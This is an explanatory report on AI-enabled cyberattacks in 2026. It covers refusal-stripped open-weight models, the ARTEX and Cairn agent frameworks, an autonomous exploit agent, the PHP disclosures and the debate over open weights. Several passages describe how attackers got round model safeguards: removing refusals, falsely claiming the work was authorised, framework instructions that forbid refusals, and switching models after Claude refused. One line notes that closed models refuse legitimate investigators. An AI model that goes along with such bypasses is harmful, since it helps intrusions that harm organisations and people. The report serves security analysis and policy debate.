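The $4,400 also has to be spent only once, because whoever removes the refusals can share the altered copy. With a hosted model, each attacker has to get past the safeguards separately.

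The model's page on Hugging Face shows 410,074 downloads in one month, 37 quantised versions and three versions that other people have trained further. Quantising a model means storing its parameters less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Most of the quantised versions therefore probably had nothing to do with misuse. Tom's Hardware points out that open models with their refusals removed are common on Hugging Face and that people make them mainly for simulated attacks, so it finds Anthropic's result unsurprising.

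Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. An attacker can rent servers or use the smaller Flash version, so the memory requirement stops beginners more than organised groups. Companies that host the model for others can also monitor their customers, but nobody can make every host do so.

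Better refusal training would do little to change this. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that people who run such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments distrust open weights. Its phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is harsh on a company that trained refusals into its model and delayed the release. But Irregular also met no refusals in its tests, and CAISI reached a similar view of the model's abilities, so Anthropic's commercial interest is more a reason to question its emphasis than to question its numbers. Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings.

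### The case for publishing the weights

Supporters of open release can accept these test results and still favour publication, because people who repair software need the same abilities as attackers. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. It helps most where closed models are unavailable. For example, the Chinese firms that Anthropic bars can now search the code of their routers and cameras for flaws with a model that comes close to Mythos Preview.

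Access to a closed model can also end without warning. The US export controls of June led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 worldwide, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that this raised doubts about relying on US providers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, whether by a hospital's software supplier or by an attacker.

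Open weights also let a supplier keep its unpatched code private by running the model on its own machines. OpenVuln offers some of the same help without published weights, but its users have to trust Z.ai with the flaws it finds, and foreign companies may hesitate because Chinese law gives the state early knowledge of flaws. But a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to own the hardware for the full model, and will probably have to choose between a hosted service and the weaker Flash version.

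Closed models can also refuse legitimate work, because an investigator's questions may look like an attacker's. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, and Hugging Face used open models to defend itself.

A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments spend less effort on guardrails and export bans, and more on securing government and private systems. Open models caught up quickly, which supports the claim that the battle is unwinnable. But even a temporary delay can be useful, because it gives people time to install patches and do the security work the commentary recommends.

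The strongest objection to this release comes from Z.ai's own figures. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws. GLM-5.3 was only slightly better at finding them than Kimi K3, which was already free to download, and its largest gains were in exploiting them. Defenders also use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real or to persuade a vendor to fix it, but a small group of vetted testers can do much of that work. Z.ai had planned to limit the exploit features to such a group, and it could have kept that limit longer by publishing the weights later.

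## August to November 2026: attackers use freely released agent frameworks

Many of the attackers whom security firms caught using AI in the autumn of 2026 ran agent frameworks that anyone could download, with models that were cheaper and weaker than the best they could get.

A language model by itself only produces text, and a framework turns that text into actions. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the ARTEX framework gives a model a command line for running programs, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Another framework, Cairn, works in a loop. The model reviews the facts confirmed so far and picks the next action, then Cairn runs it and records the result as a new fact. Users of either framework can connect whichever model they like.

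An ordinary model can do damage this way because many break-ins need patience more than skill. Suppose the company that sold the hospital its scan archive has forgotten an old login page that still uses its factory password. Anyone who found the page could get in, but few criminals would spend days checking every page of a hundred suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of the US security firm CrowdStrike said that an intruder at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. At those rates, the agents could waste 97% of their commands and still issue as many useful ones as the person.

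### ARTEX in use

A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. He said it was for organisations to use on systems they were authorised to test.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX | 0 |
| August | First malicious use known to the FBI | 6 to 36 |
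| 7 October | CrowdStrike links ARTEX to thefts from South Korean banks | 73 |
| 8 October | Autumn-27 withdraws the code | 74 |
| 17 October | An espionage group, Vapor Panda, begins using ARTEX | 83 |
| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert | 110 |

CrowdStrike traced the South Korean thefts to one likely operator, a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that he used ARTEX, mainly with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to find flaws and break into services. He also asked Anthropic's Claude to help find groups that might buy the data. He got into one bank through a service brokers use to check on loans, and into another through a system for employees' phones. According to the FBI, about 67,000 people were affected. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks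 Worldwide* (2026) reports that South Korean police also arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

The best-known case began at ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and considers aligned with the Chinese state, obtained the credentials that ConnectWise's backup service used to enter customers' Microsoft 365 tenants (each customer's separate part of the service). Microsoft counted more than 2,250 tenants where the group tried to sign in, which Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) overstates as access to that many. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security firm Huntress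 had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October, and a day later counted attempts at almost 1,000, of which more than 300 succeeded.

AI probably contributed less to this attack than the headlines suggested. Storm-0940 also used ARTEX to guess passwords at eight organisations, and all of the more than 151,000 attempts failed. The attackers got into the systems of ConnectWise's customers with stolen credentials, and Huntress thought their orderly sweep through the tenants looked like a script working from a list. ARTEX could still speed up the steps before and after the break-in. Microsoft says that in several of the group's attacks, the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access was under three hours.

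ConnectWise took its backup service offline, so customers whose tenants the attackers had not entered also lost the service for days. The company found no sign that the attackers had reached the existing backups.

Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike links to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence firms. The Vanguard USA reports that CrowdStrike counted about 140 of the organisations as compromised, including some cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in at only nine organisations.

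The FBI's alert lists attacks on finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors, though IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that the alert identifies no hospital or government department that attackers had breached with ARTEX. The alert also warns that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. The evidence that the framework increases the scale of attacks is better than the evidence that it helps beginners. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 have been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike regarded Vapor Panda as sophisticated before the group used AI.

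### Could the author recall it?

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX the day after CrowdStrike published its findings. In a statement quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *被用来网攻韩国银行后 中国开发者将ARTEX转为闭源*, he said he would stop updating ARTEX and make it closed source because of the misuse. He condemned unauthorised use and accepted no responsibility for it. The GitHub page went offline, but other people already had the code, and Vapor Panda started using it nine days later.

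In early November Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, and the other 815 or so looked like separate installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Some may belong to honest testers, since only 155 of the machines also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. The scan would also miss any installations that aren't visible from the internet. By late November Microsoft had seen at least six groups use ARTEX, including two from North Korea as well as Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into US phone companies.

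Nobody can tell whether the withdrawal slowed the spread, because there is no comparable count from before 8 October. The withdrawal ended the author's own updates, but other people maintain copies, and even without updates a copy improves when its user connects a better model.

The Chinese security company ThreatBook said in October that ARTEX had begun as a personal project by one of its product leads. In November it claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling access to a paid edition, ARTEX Pro, as Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports. Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks. ThreatBook can vet its customers, as the owner of Cobalt Strike does, but anyone it turned away could still use a free copy.

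### Cairn and the familiar flaws

The clearest evidence of what a modest model can do in a framework comes from Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes its findings on Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn in August and September. They ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, often typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal to start one. They gained access to or took data from 10 of the organisations. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran all the operations, probably to collect intelligence for China.

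Thirteen operations used GLM-5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro. These were not frontier models, as the UK's AI Security Institute had already shown for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. None of the models refused. The attackers told them the work was authorised, and Cairn's standard instructions forbid refusals.

At a US teachers' union, the attackers accessed more than a million member records. At an industry standards body, they overwrote a document for a vote in progress. They got in through weak or default passwords, faulty permission checks, exposed cloud services and old, publicly known flaws. Unit 42 concludes that AI raised the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity.

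This limits how much a head start helps defenders. Project Glasswing's partners could use their head start to repair flaws in widely used software, but software vendors can't patch a default password that a union forgot to change.

Amazon's security researchers found an exception to Unit 42's conclusion. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), in September someone gave Cairn agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to break in. At one university, the agents failed for nearly a day, during which they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. They then found an unreported flaw in an open-source program for analysing medical images, and went from studying the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

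The flaw was a zero-day, and any hospital running the same program would have had it too. But it was a common kind of mistake in how the program handled the names of uploaded files. Cairn's agents can therefore find unknown flaws in little-examined software, which is much easier than breaking a modern browser. Small projects like this one are also the least likely to have had a strong model search their code first.

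### What people, frameworks and models each added

| Campaign | What people supplied | What the model did through the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's case (Cairn) | Targets, goals, an extra set of attack skills and, for one target, shared passwords | Chose and carried out the steps at 19 or more organisations |
| East Asian universities (Cairn) | Server addresses and a goal; later, a route into a second university | Tried many approaches and found an unknown flaw |
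| Vapor Panda (ARTEX) | Targets, decisions at important points and old stolen keys | Worked on several intrusions at once and changed course after failures |
| Schools in Africa and Latin America (CyberStrikeAI) | The first break-in, done by hand | Mapped the network and helped take over administrator accounts in three to four days |

Vapor Panda's keys came from a 2022 copy of a Greek government body's mail directory. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the operator gave the keys to the agents, which used them to read mailboxes. Without those keys, an attacker would have needed another way into the mailboxes, whichever framework they used.

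Nobody has run the same attacks with the same models and no framework, so these cases can't show how much of the damage came from the model and how much from the framework. The model matters, because the attackers Unit 42 described seem to have switched from DeepSeek's Flash model to the stronger Pro when a target was hard to breach. A framework also doesn't guarantee success. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an attacker had DeepSeek choose targets and try published exploits by itself, and every attempt failed. He also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked.

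Check Point, another security firm, got into the databases of ten badly secured ARTEX installations. In one campaign, agents spent about two weeks attacking services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps. *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the agents stole more than 300 app-signing certificates, of which three were usable. Running the models cost between $700 and $1,500, or about $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

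Another attacker gave agents 292 objectives related to stealing cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but earned him nothing. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) explains that they sometimes mistook a normal server reply for a successful theft. The owners of the systems still had to remove the intruders. Operators who leave their own databases open are probably less careful than most, so other ARTEX users may get better results.

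Three of these ten installations had American models configured, and Check Point saw safeguards take effect only with Claude Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. When a framework accepts almost any model, an attacker refused by one can switch to the best model that will comply, and loses only the difference in capability between the two.

### Google's exploit_agent

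In the campaigns above, people picked the targets or at least set the goals. In the autumn, Rohit Nambiar, a Google analyst, said there was still no evidence of hacking without human involvement, but in November Google reported that it had found such evidence.

Google's researchers found an unsecured server running a system called exploit_agent, connected to several language models. The system watched for software updates and compared the code before and after each patch to find the flaw. It then wrote an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. Comparing code this way is called patch diffing, and GLM-5.3 and other models had already done it in tests. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) adds that data on the server suggested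 the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

A person still built the system and connected the models, and the server is better evidence of what the system was designed to do than of how often it succeeded. But such a system removes a delay that has protected users, because nobody has to notice a patch and decide it is worth studying. Attackers can already be quick. According to the security company GreyNoise, an August campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, began four days after the disclosure of two flaws and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably also used AI to build the exploits.

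### Stolen access to models

Attackers also steal access to models by copying a company's API key, which lets them run the model at that company's expense. Google's Mandiant handled several such thefts in 2026. Thieves ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day for some victims, and in the worst cases victims lost $1 million before they could stop the theft. Thieves resell the access through underground shops for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure use.

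Amazon set up decoy systems and recorded ARTEX agents looking for these keys in October and early November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the thieves used stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys. Amazon could watch only its own decoys, so it couldn't check what the agents claimed to have taken elsewhere.

Attackers have little reason to buy stolen access on price alone. The campaign that stole the iPhone certificates processed about 36 billion tokens at a cost of two to four cents per million. Even at the lowest resale price, the same work would have cost $3,600. Buying makes more sense for someone who wants a stronger model, or who wants to appear in the developer's records under another customer's name. Account checks then fail, as they do when someone steals a vetted defender's account. The developer can cancel the stolen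 key, but that also cuts off the customer who owns it.

### What a framework's author can do

Autumn-27 had several options before he published ARTEX.

| Measure | What it could have done | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Supply only vetted users | Kept the tool from most strangers and made leaks easier to trace | Customers can pass on copies, as happened with Cobalt Strike |
| Run it on the author's own servers and keep logs | Let him notice misuse and close accounts | Honest testers would have to trust him with their clients' secrets |
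| Leave out the modules that carry out attacks | Slowed down beginners | Skilled users can add their own |
| Give security firms a copy first | Let them prepare to detect it before attackers had it | Attackers can alter some of the signs |

Vetting and hosting would have given him the most control, but only if he had never published the code. Leaving out attack modules would have done less. The attackers Unit 42 described added a set of attack skills that the public version of Cairn lacks, and Microsoft says ARTEX relies on existing tools and techniques.

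Warning defenders first, as the developers of SATAN did in 1995, would have caused honest users almost no inconvenience. Early warning suits ARTEX well because the framework does not hide its activity by default. Its rapid bursts of varied requests stand out in network records, and Help Net Security notes that this behaviour is harder to disguise than an address. Defenders could have had detection rules ready on 26 July, but the FBI's advice on spotting ARTEX came 110 days later. The benefit may not last, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that people could build quieter frameworks.

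Other measures would have made almost no difference. Attackers would have ignored a notice that the tool was for authorised testing, and they could have deleted any built-in check or log because they ran the code themselves. Withdrawing the code on the first day of abuse, rather than in October, would still have left copies with the attackers already using it.

The case for publishing such a framework is that attackers can assemble one anyway, while a small company that can't afford professional testers gets a free way to check its own systems. Attackers do have alternatives. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the machines that ran ARTEX, and Google tracks three frameworks besides these two. One more framework therefore seems to add little risk, but many developers reasoned this way, and together they produced the supply that attackers now choose from. We don't know how many companies have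 used ARTEX to fix their own systems.

Autumn-27 denies any part in the attacks, and no public evidence connects him with them. It is harder to accept that he bears no responsibility. He could have foreseen the misuse, because criminals had started using HexStrike AI, a similar free framework, within days of a major disclosure the year before. He also could have given security firms a few weeks with ARTEX before releasing it, which he didn't need a company or a licence to do.

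## October and November 2026: more disclosed flaws, and a dispute over the harm

While attackers were adopting ARTEX and Cairn, a series of serious flaws in widely used software became public. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* lists five major incidents between 16 and 23 October. People on social media, and then in the security industry, began calling the month "Black October". The table adds a sixth entry, an earlier GitLab flaw that attackers targeted in the same week.

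| What was wrong | Patch or other remedy | First dated attack attempt | Known damage by early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, a programming language for websites: two flaws | 21 October | 17 October | Attackers controlled at least 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, Google's data compression library: one flaw | 21 October | By 26 October | Few public details |
| GitLab, which stores and builds companies' code: one flaw | 21 October | None reported | None reported |
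| GitLab: a similar, earlier flaw | 12 October | 20 October | Attacks continuing, no confirmed victim |
| Plex Media Server, for streaming films from home: four flaws | Early August | 17 October | Cryptocurrency miners on an unknown number of servers |
| eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identity: eight weak keys | 17 October | None reported | None reported |

The name covers very different problems. The eMudhra keys were one company's mistake, and Plex had fixed its software more than two months before the attacks. AI's role is best documented in the PHP case.

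### How researchers found the PHP flaws

About 70% of websites run on PHP. PHP limits how much memory each request can use, and if a request reaches the limit, PHP stops and runs its clean-up code. If it was halfway through building a list, the clean-up code treats the list as complete. An attacker can arrange a request so that the leftover bytes make the server run commands. In the second, related flaw, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already released, which a later request can corrupt. Neither attack needs a password, and a website can be vulnerable even if its own code has no mistakes.

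People had suspected a flaw of this kind since 2004, and PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif began to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, at the request of the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. On 11 August a Calif researcher identified an exploitable flaw, and OpenAI's researchers did so the same day. They used GPT-5.6 Sol.

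Wiz, a Google-owned security company, found flaws independently. Its researchers used their own system, Wiz Atlas, with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). The models helped them study failures, refine exploits and test patches.

People still did much of the work. The consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a human decided where to look, and Calif's Ryan Austin said that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". But Wiz's Sagi Tzadik said the flaw had gone unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

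Tom's Hardware objects that the flaws were effectively harmless until researchers applied AI to them. That would be a good reason to leave them alone if nobody else had a comparable model. But several teams found the same weakness independently, and Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all used GPT-5.6 Sol. Such rediscovery would be unlikely if the search for flaws were random, as Rescorla assumes.

### An embargo that broke

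The finders, PHP's maintainers, hosting companies and government agencies kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while they prepared a repair. The repair took that long because it meant changing PHP's engine without breaking other people's extensions. Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have allowed enough time, but a 30-day deadline like Anthropic's new one would have run out on 10 September, almost six weeks before the patch.

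PHP planned to publish on 22 October, but details appeared online on 20 October. One person who posted them was a self-employed consultant, who said his contact had told him there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* also reports that the security company Chainguard released its fix more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by saying he had consulted other researchers and given the fix to everyone, not just his customers. By then, an early fix could help attackers less than usual, because Amazon had seen exploit code from about 02:00 UTC on 21 October. PHP released the patch twelve hours later.

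At least one attacker seems to have known sooner. Amazon's decoy systems recorded an attempt on 17 October, from an address that hid its origin. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details, which could have come from a leak or another independent discovery. The PHP Foundation's director said there was no reported exploitation before the fix. That is consistent with Amazon's record only if she meant successful attacks on real systems.

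*AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes figures from Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night.

Few of them seem to have worked. An attacker can't see a server's memory, and the memory's layout depends on the PHP version, its extensions and the application, so an exploit built for one server usually fails on another. Three weeks later, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had overestimated the threat.

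The best-documented break-ins hit firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, whose management pages run on PHP. An attacker combined the new flaws with one in Linux and took full control of 24 firewalls in four countries. The security firm Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

Most of the visible disruption came from precautionary shutdowns, which cut people off from services whether or not those services would have been attacked. The FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised owners who couldn't patch to take their sites offline. Britain took 32 government services offline. TRT Haber's *PHP'deki güvenlik açığı nedeniyle dünya çapında çok sayıda site kapatıldı* reports that the Netherlands closed DigiD, which citizens use to log in to public services, and that Japan's health ministry suspended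 a site with information about long-term care.

### What is unknown about GitLab

The GitLab flaw patched on 21 October let an outsider run commands on a company's GitLab server by sending it a specially made search pattern. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty, but ChannelNews' *GitLab corrige une faille critique datant de 2014* doesn't name them. A researcher using the name joaxcar reported a similar flaw, which GitLab patched on 12 October. Whether AI was used to find either flaw, and if so which model, is not public.

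GitLab handled both flaws in the usual way, repairing its own hosted service first and then releasing patches for customers who run their own servers. The second flaw dated from 2014 and affected so many versions that GitLab patched seven branches of its software, including some it no longer normally supports, according to ilSoftware.it's *GitLab, vulnerabilità da 10 su 10*. The two flaws were so alike that someone may have found the second by studying the repair for the first, but nobody has confirmed this.

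The speed of exploitation is easier to establish. The security company Rapid7 had a working exploit for the first flaw within a day of the patch, according to SC Media's *GitLab patches 10.0 flaw in its CE and EE products*. Eight days after the patch, someone attacked the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. Alpine had tried to update but had installed 19.3.4, one version before the patched 19.3.5.

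AI had a documented role in an earlier GitLab case. The company depthfirst said its AI system had flagged two flaws in a component that GitLab uses, and its researchers then combined them by hand into an attack. They told GitLab on 5 June, and GitLab patched it five days later. The Hacker News' *Researcher Publishes GitLab RCE PoC Letting Authenticated Users Run Commands as Git* (2026) reported that GitLab had listed the repair among ordinary bug fixes, without a CVE. Administrators therefore had no reason to hurry to install it, although anyone comparing the old and new versions could see the change. Depthfirst published its exploit in July.

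### What the totals show

Google's analysts found that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. They counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). If zero-days were independent, random variation around that average would produce a count this high in fewer than one in ten thousand months. They aren't independent, because one group may use several together, so the August count is weaker evidence than those odds imply, but it still suggests that something had changed.

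Mosk's study of firms with early access to Mythos Preview found many more disclosures but no clear rise in attacks. Google's count can also be right, because it covers everyone's software, while Mosk studied 13 firms. Those firms had about four zero-days a month. If they stayed at four while all other software went from four to 18, the total would rise from eight to 22. This is only an illustration, because the two counts use different records.

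The periods also differ: Mosk's rough count of exploited flaws stops in May, so it can't show what happened in August. Even together, the two results don't prove that early access protected the 13 firms, because attackers may have turned to less carefully maintained software for other reasons.

Neither count measures how quickly attacks follow disclosure. Mandiant found that attacks in 2025 began, on average, seven days before the patch. That remains the best general figure, and there seems to be no comparable average for autumn 2026. Single cases can be very fast. SC Media's *Max severity GitLab path traversal flaw under active reconnaissance* reports that after GitLab patched another serious flaw on 10 September, a company's decoys recorded probes by 06:00 UTC the next day. Attacks on Plex began more than two months after the patch, but only a day after somebody published a detailed description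 of the flaw. These cases became news because attackers were interested in them, so we can't generalize from them to the typical flaw.

### The work of repairing and checking

PHP, the language behind most of the web, has a very small staff. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Work on the memory problem had "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months" after 2024. In its review of the incident, the foundation admits management mistakes but adds that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the repair full-time and, by the end, around the clock and through weekends.

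Some help had arrived before October. In May The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded security team for PHP's wider collection of projects. In August that team published *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (The PHP Foundation, 2026), which tells volunteers who receive a report of a flaw to expect to return to it over several days. A tool can therefore produce, in minutes, enough reports to occupy a volunteer for a month.

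The official patch also didn't reach everyone. Nearly 73% of PHP installations used versions that the project no longer supports. PHP published minimal source-code fixes for three of the older versions, and volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý prepared updates. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one.

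After the patches came out, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online. Google's analysts say language models wrote them, and security teams had to check each one. If a check takes two hours, checking 300 fake exploits takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one person's work. Checking was harder because a real PHP exploit also fails on the wrong server, so one failed test doesn't prove that the code is fake.

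Responders faced similar uncertainty about their own systems. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package PHP for their users, sometimes add a repair without changing PHP's version number, so a repaired server can look vulnerable. Alpine had the opposite problem. It installed a repaired version of GitLab after the attack on its server but was still vulnerable, because the repair was in GitLab's copy of the programming language Ruby and Alpine used the standard one. Alpine found no evidence of a successful break-in but couldn't rule one out, so it rebuilt the server, reset every password and replaced its GitLab secret keys.

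Shared components spread this work further, as they would with the image library. Microsoft and Amazon each had to update products that contain Brotli. By 28 October the Dutch cyber security centre was tracking 757 products for the PHP flaws alone and did not yet know the status of 354.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks before these events that people had exaggerated the danger of open weights. He said GLM-5.3 was roughly as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and had been available as open weights for over a month, yet little had visibly changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April.

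Lambert expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, he compares this expectation with three statements from April.

| Who | Claim | What it predicts | What had happened by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | If such abilities spread to careless actors, the effects could be severe | Possible serious harm to economies, public safety or national security, with no date | Data thefts, espionage and precautionary shutdowns |
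| Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, 9 April | The model would give attackers zero-days for nearly all software, and chaos | Many new zero-days in use at once | More zero-days, but well-documented AI attacks mostly used known flaws and stolen or weak passwords |
| Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, 10 April | A disaster if criminals or hostile states obtained it | Very large harm after such a release | No AI-caused disaster publicly established |
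| Lambert, before "Black October" | More incidents but no step change | A steady rise in attacks | A rise in exploits and a steep rise in zero-days in August |

Lambert largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive change in how people build and maintain software. He also gives more credit to those who predicted a period of instability. He still thinks finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. An attacker using the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for instance, must also get victims to visit a malicious page.

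Two months without a catastrophe are strong evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but very weak evidence against a warning without a date, such as Anthropic's. Suppose that releasing such a model creates a 20% chance of a catastrophe each year. Two months would then pass without one about 96% of the time. Somebody who initially thought this view and the view that release adds no risk were equally likely should lower their confidence in the first only from 50% to 49%. If the claim had been a 90% chance of catastrophe within those two months, their confidence should fall from 50% to 9%.

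Damage can also take longer than that. NotPetya struck 74 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a finished exploit. Lambert was writing roughly 63 days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and attackers would still have to use the model to build their exploits. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on undisclosed flaws can go unnoticed for months, so some damage from the autumn may not yet be visible.

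Even a quiet year after GLM-5.3 would be an imperfect test of Lambert's claim about April. By late August, Project Glasswing's partners had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. If attackers had obtained the weights in April, they would have had the model before any of that work. The result might not have been a disaster, but a calm autumn may partly reflect the precaution Lambert was calling unnecessary.

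The October events are no stronger as evidence against open weights. The researchers who found the PHP flaws used closed models, and nobody has shown that an open model wrote the exploits that attackers used. Google counted 22 zero-days for August, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only around August 28, so the model can account for very little of the increase. Hacktron, which sells security services, found that frontier models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed. That supports Lambert's lower estimate of what open models had added so far, though Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

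The two sides also have no agreed measure of harm. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions. Lambert thinks the cryptocurrency industry is a poor guide to what AI has changed because it has a long history of thefts. A useful prediction would specify a level of damage, a date, and the evidence needed to connect an attack to a released model.

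Some people expect the difficult period to end as defenders work through old flaws. Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, says "there’s only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, expects things to get much worse before they improve in about 18 months, or around April 2028. She also warns that AI companies can profit from selling protection against threats their own technology helps to create, which is a reason to check such forecasts against data from outside those companies.

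## What laws, agencies and industry ask of a release, up to December 2026

In December 2026, a developer could release an exploit-writing model in the European Union or the United States without anyone's permission. The developer's legal duties depended mainly on how much computing power it had used for training and how much money it made, and much less on what the model could do to other people's software.

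### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules in force. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also classify smaller models this way because of their abilities or reach. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists cyberattacks among the risks to assess.

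The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, they have the same duty to reduce risks as OpenAI or Anthropic, but fewer ways to do it once people have the weights.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model. Withdrawal would end access to a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would end only downloads from the developer.

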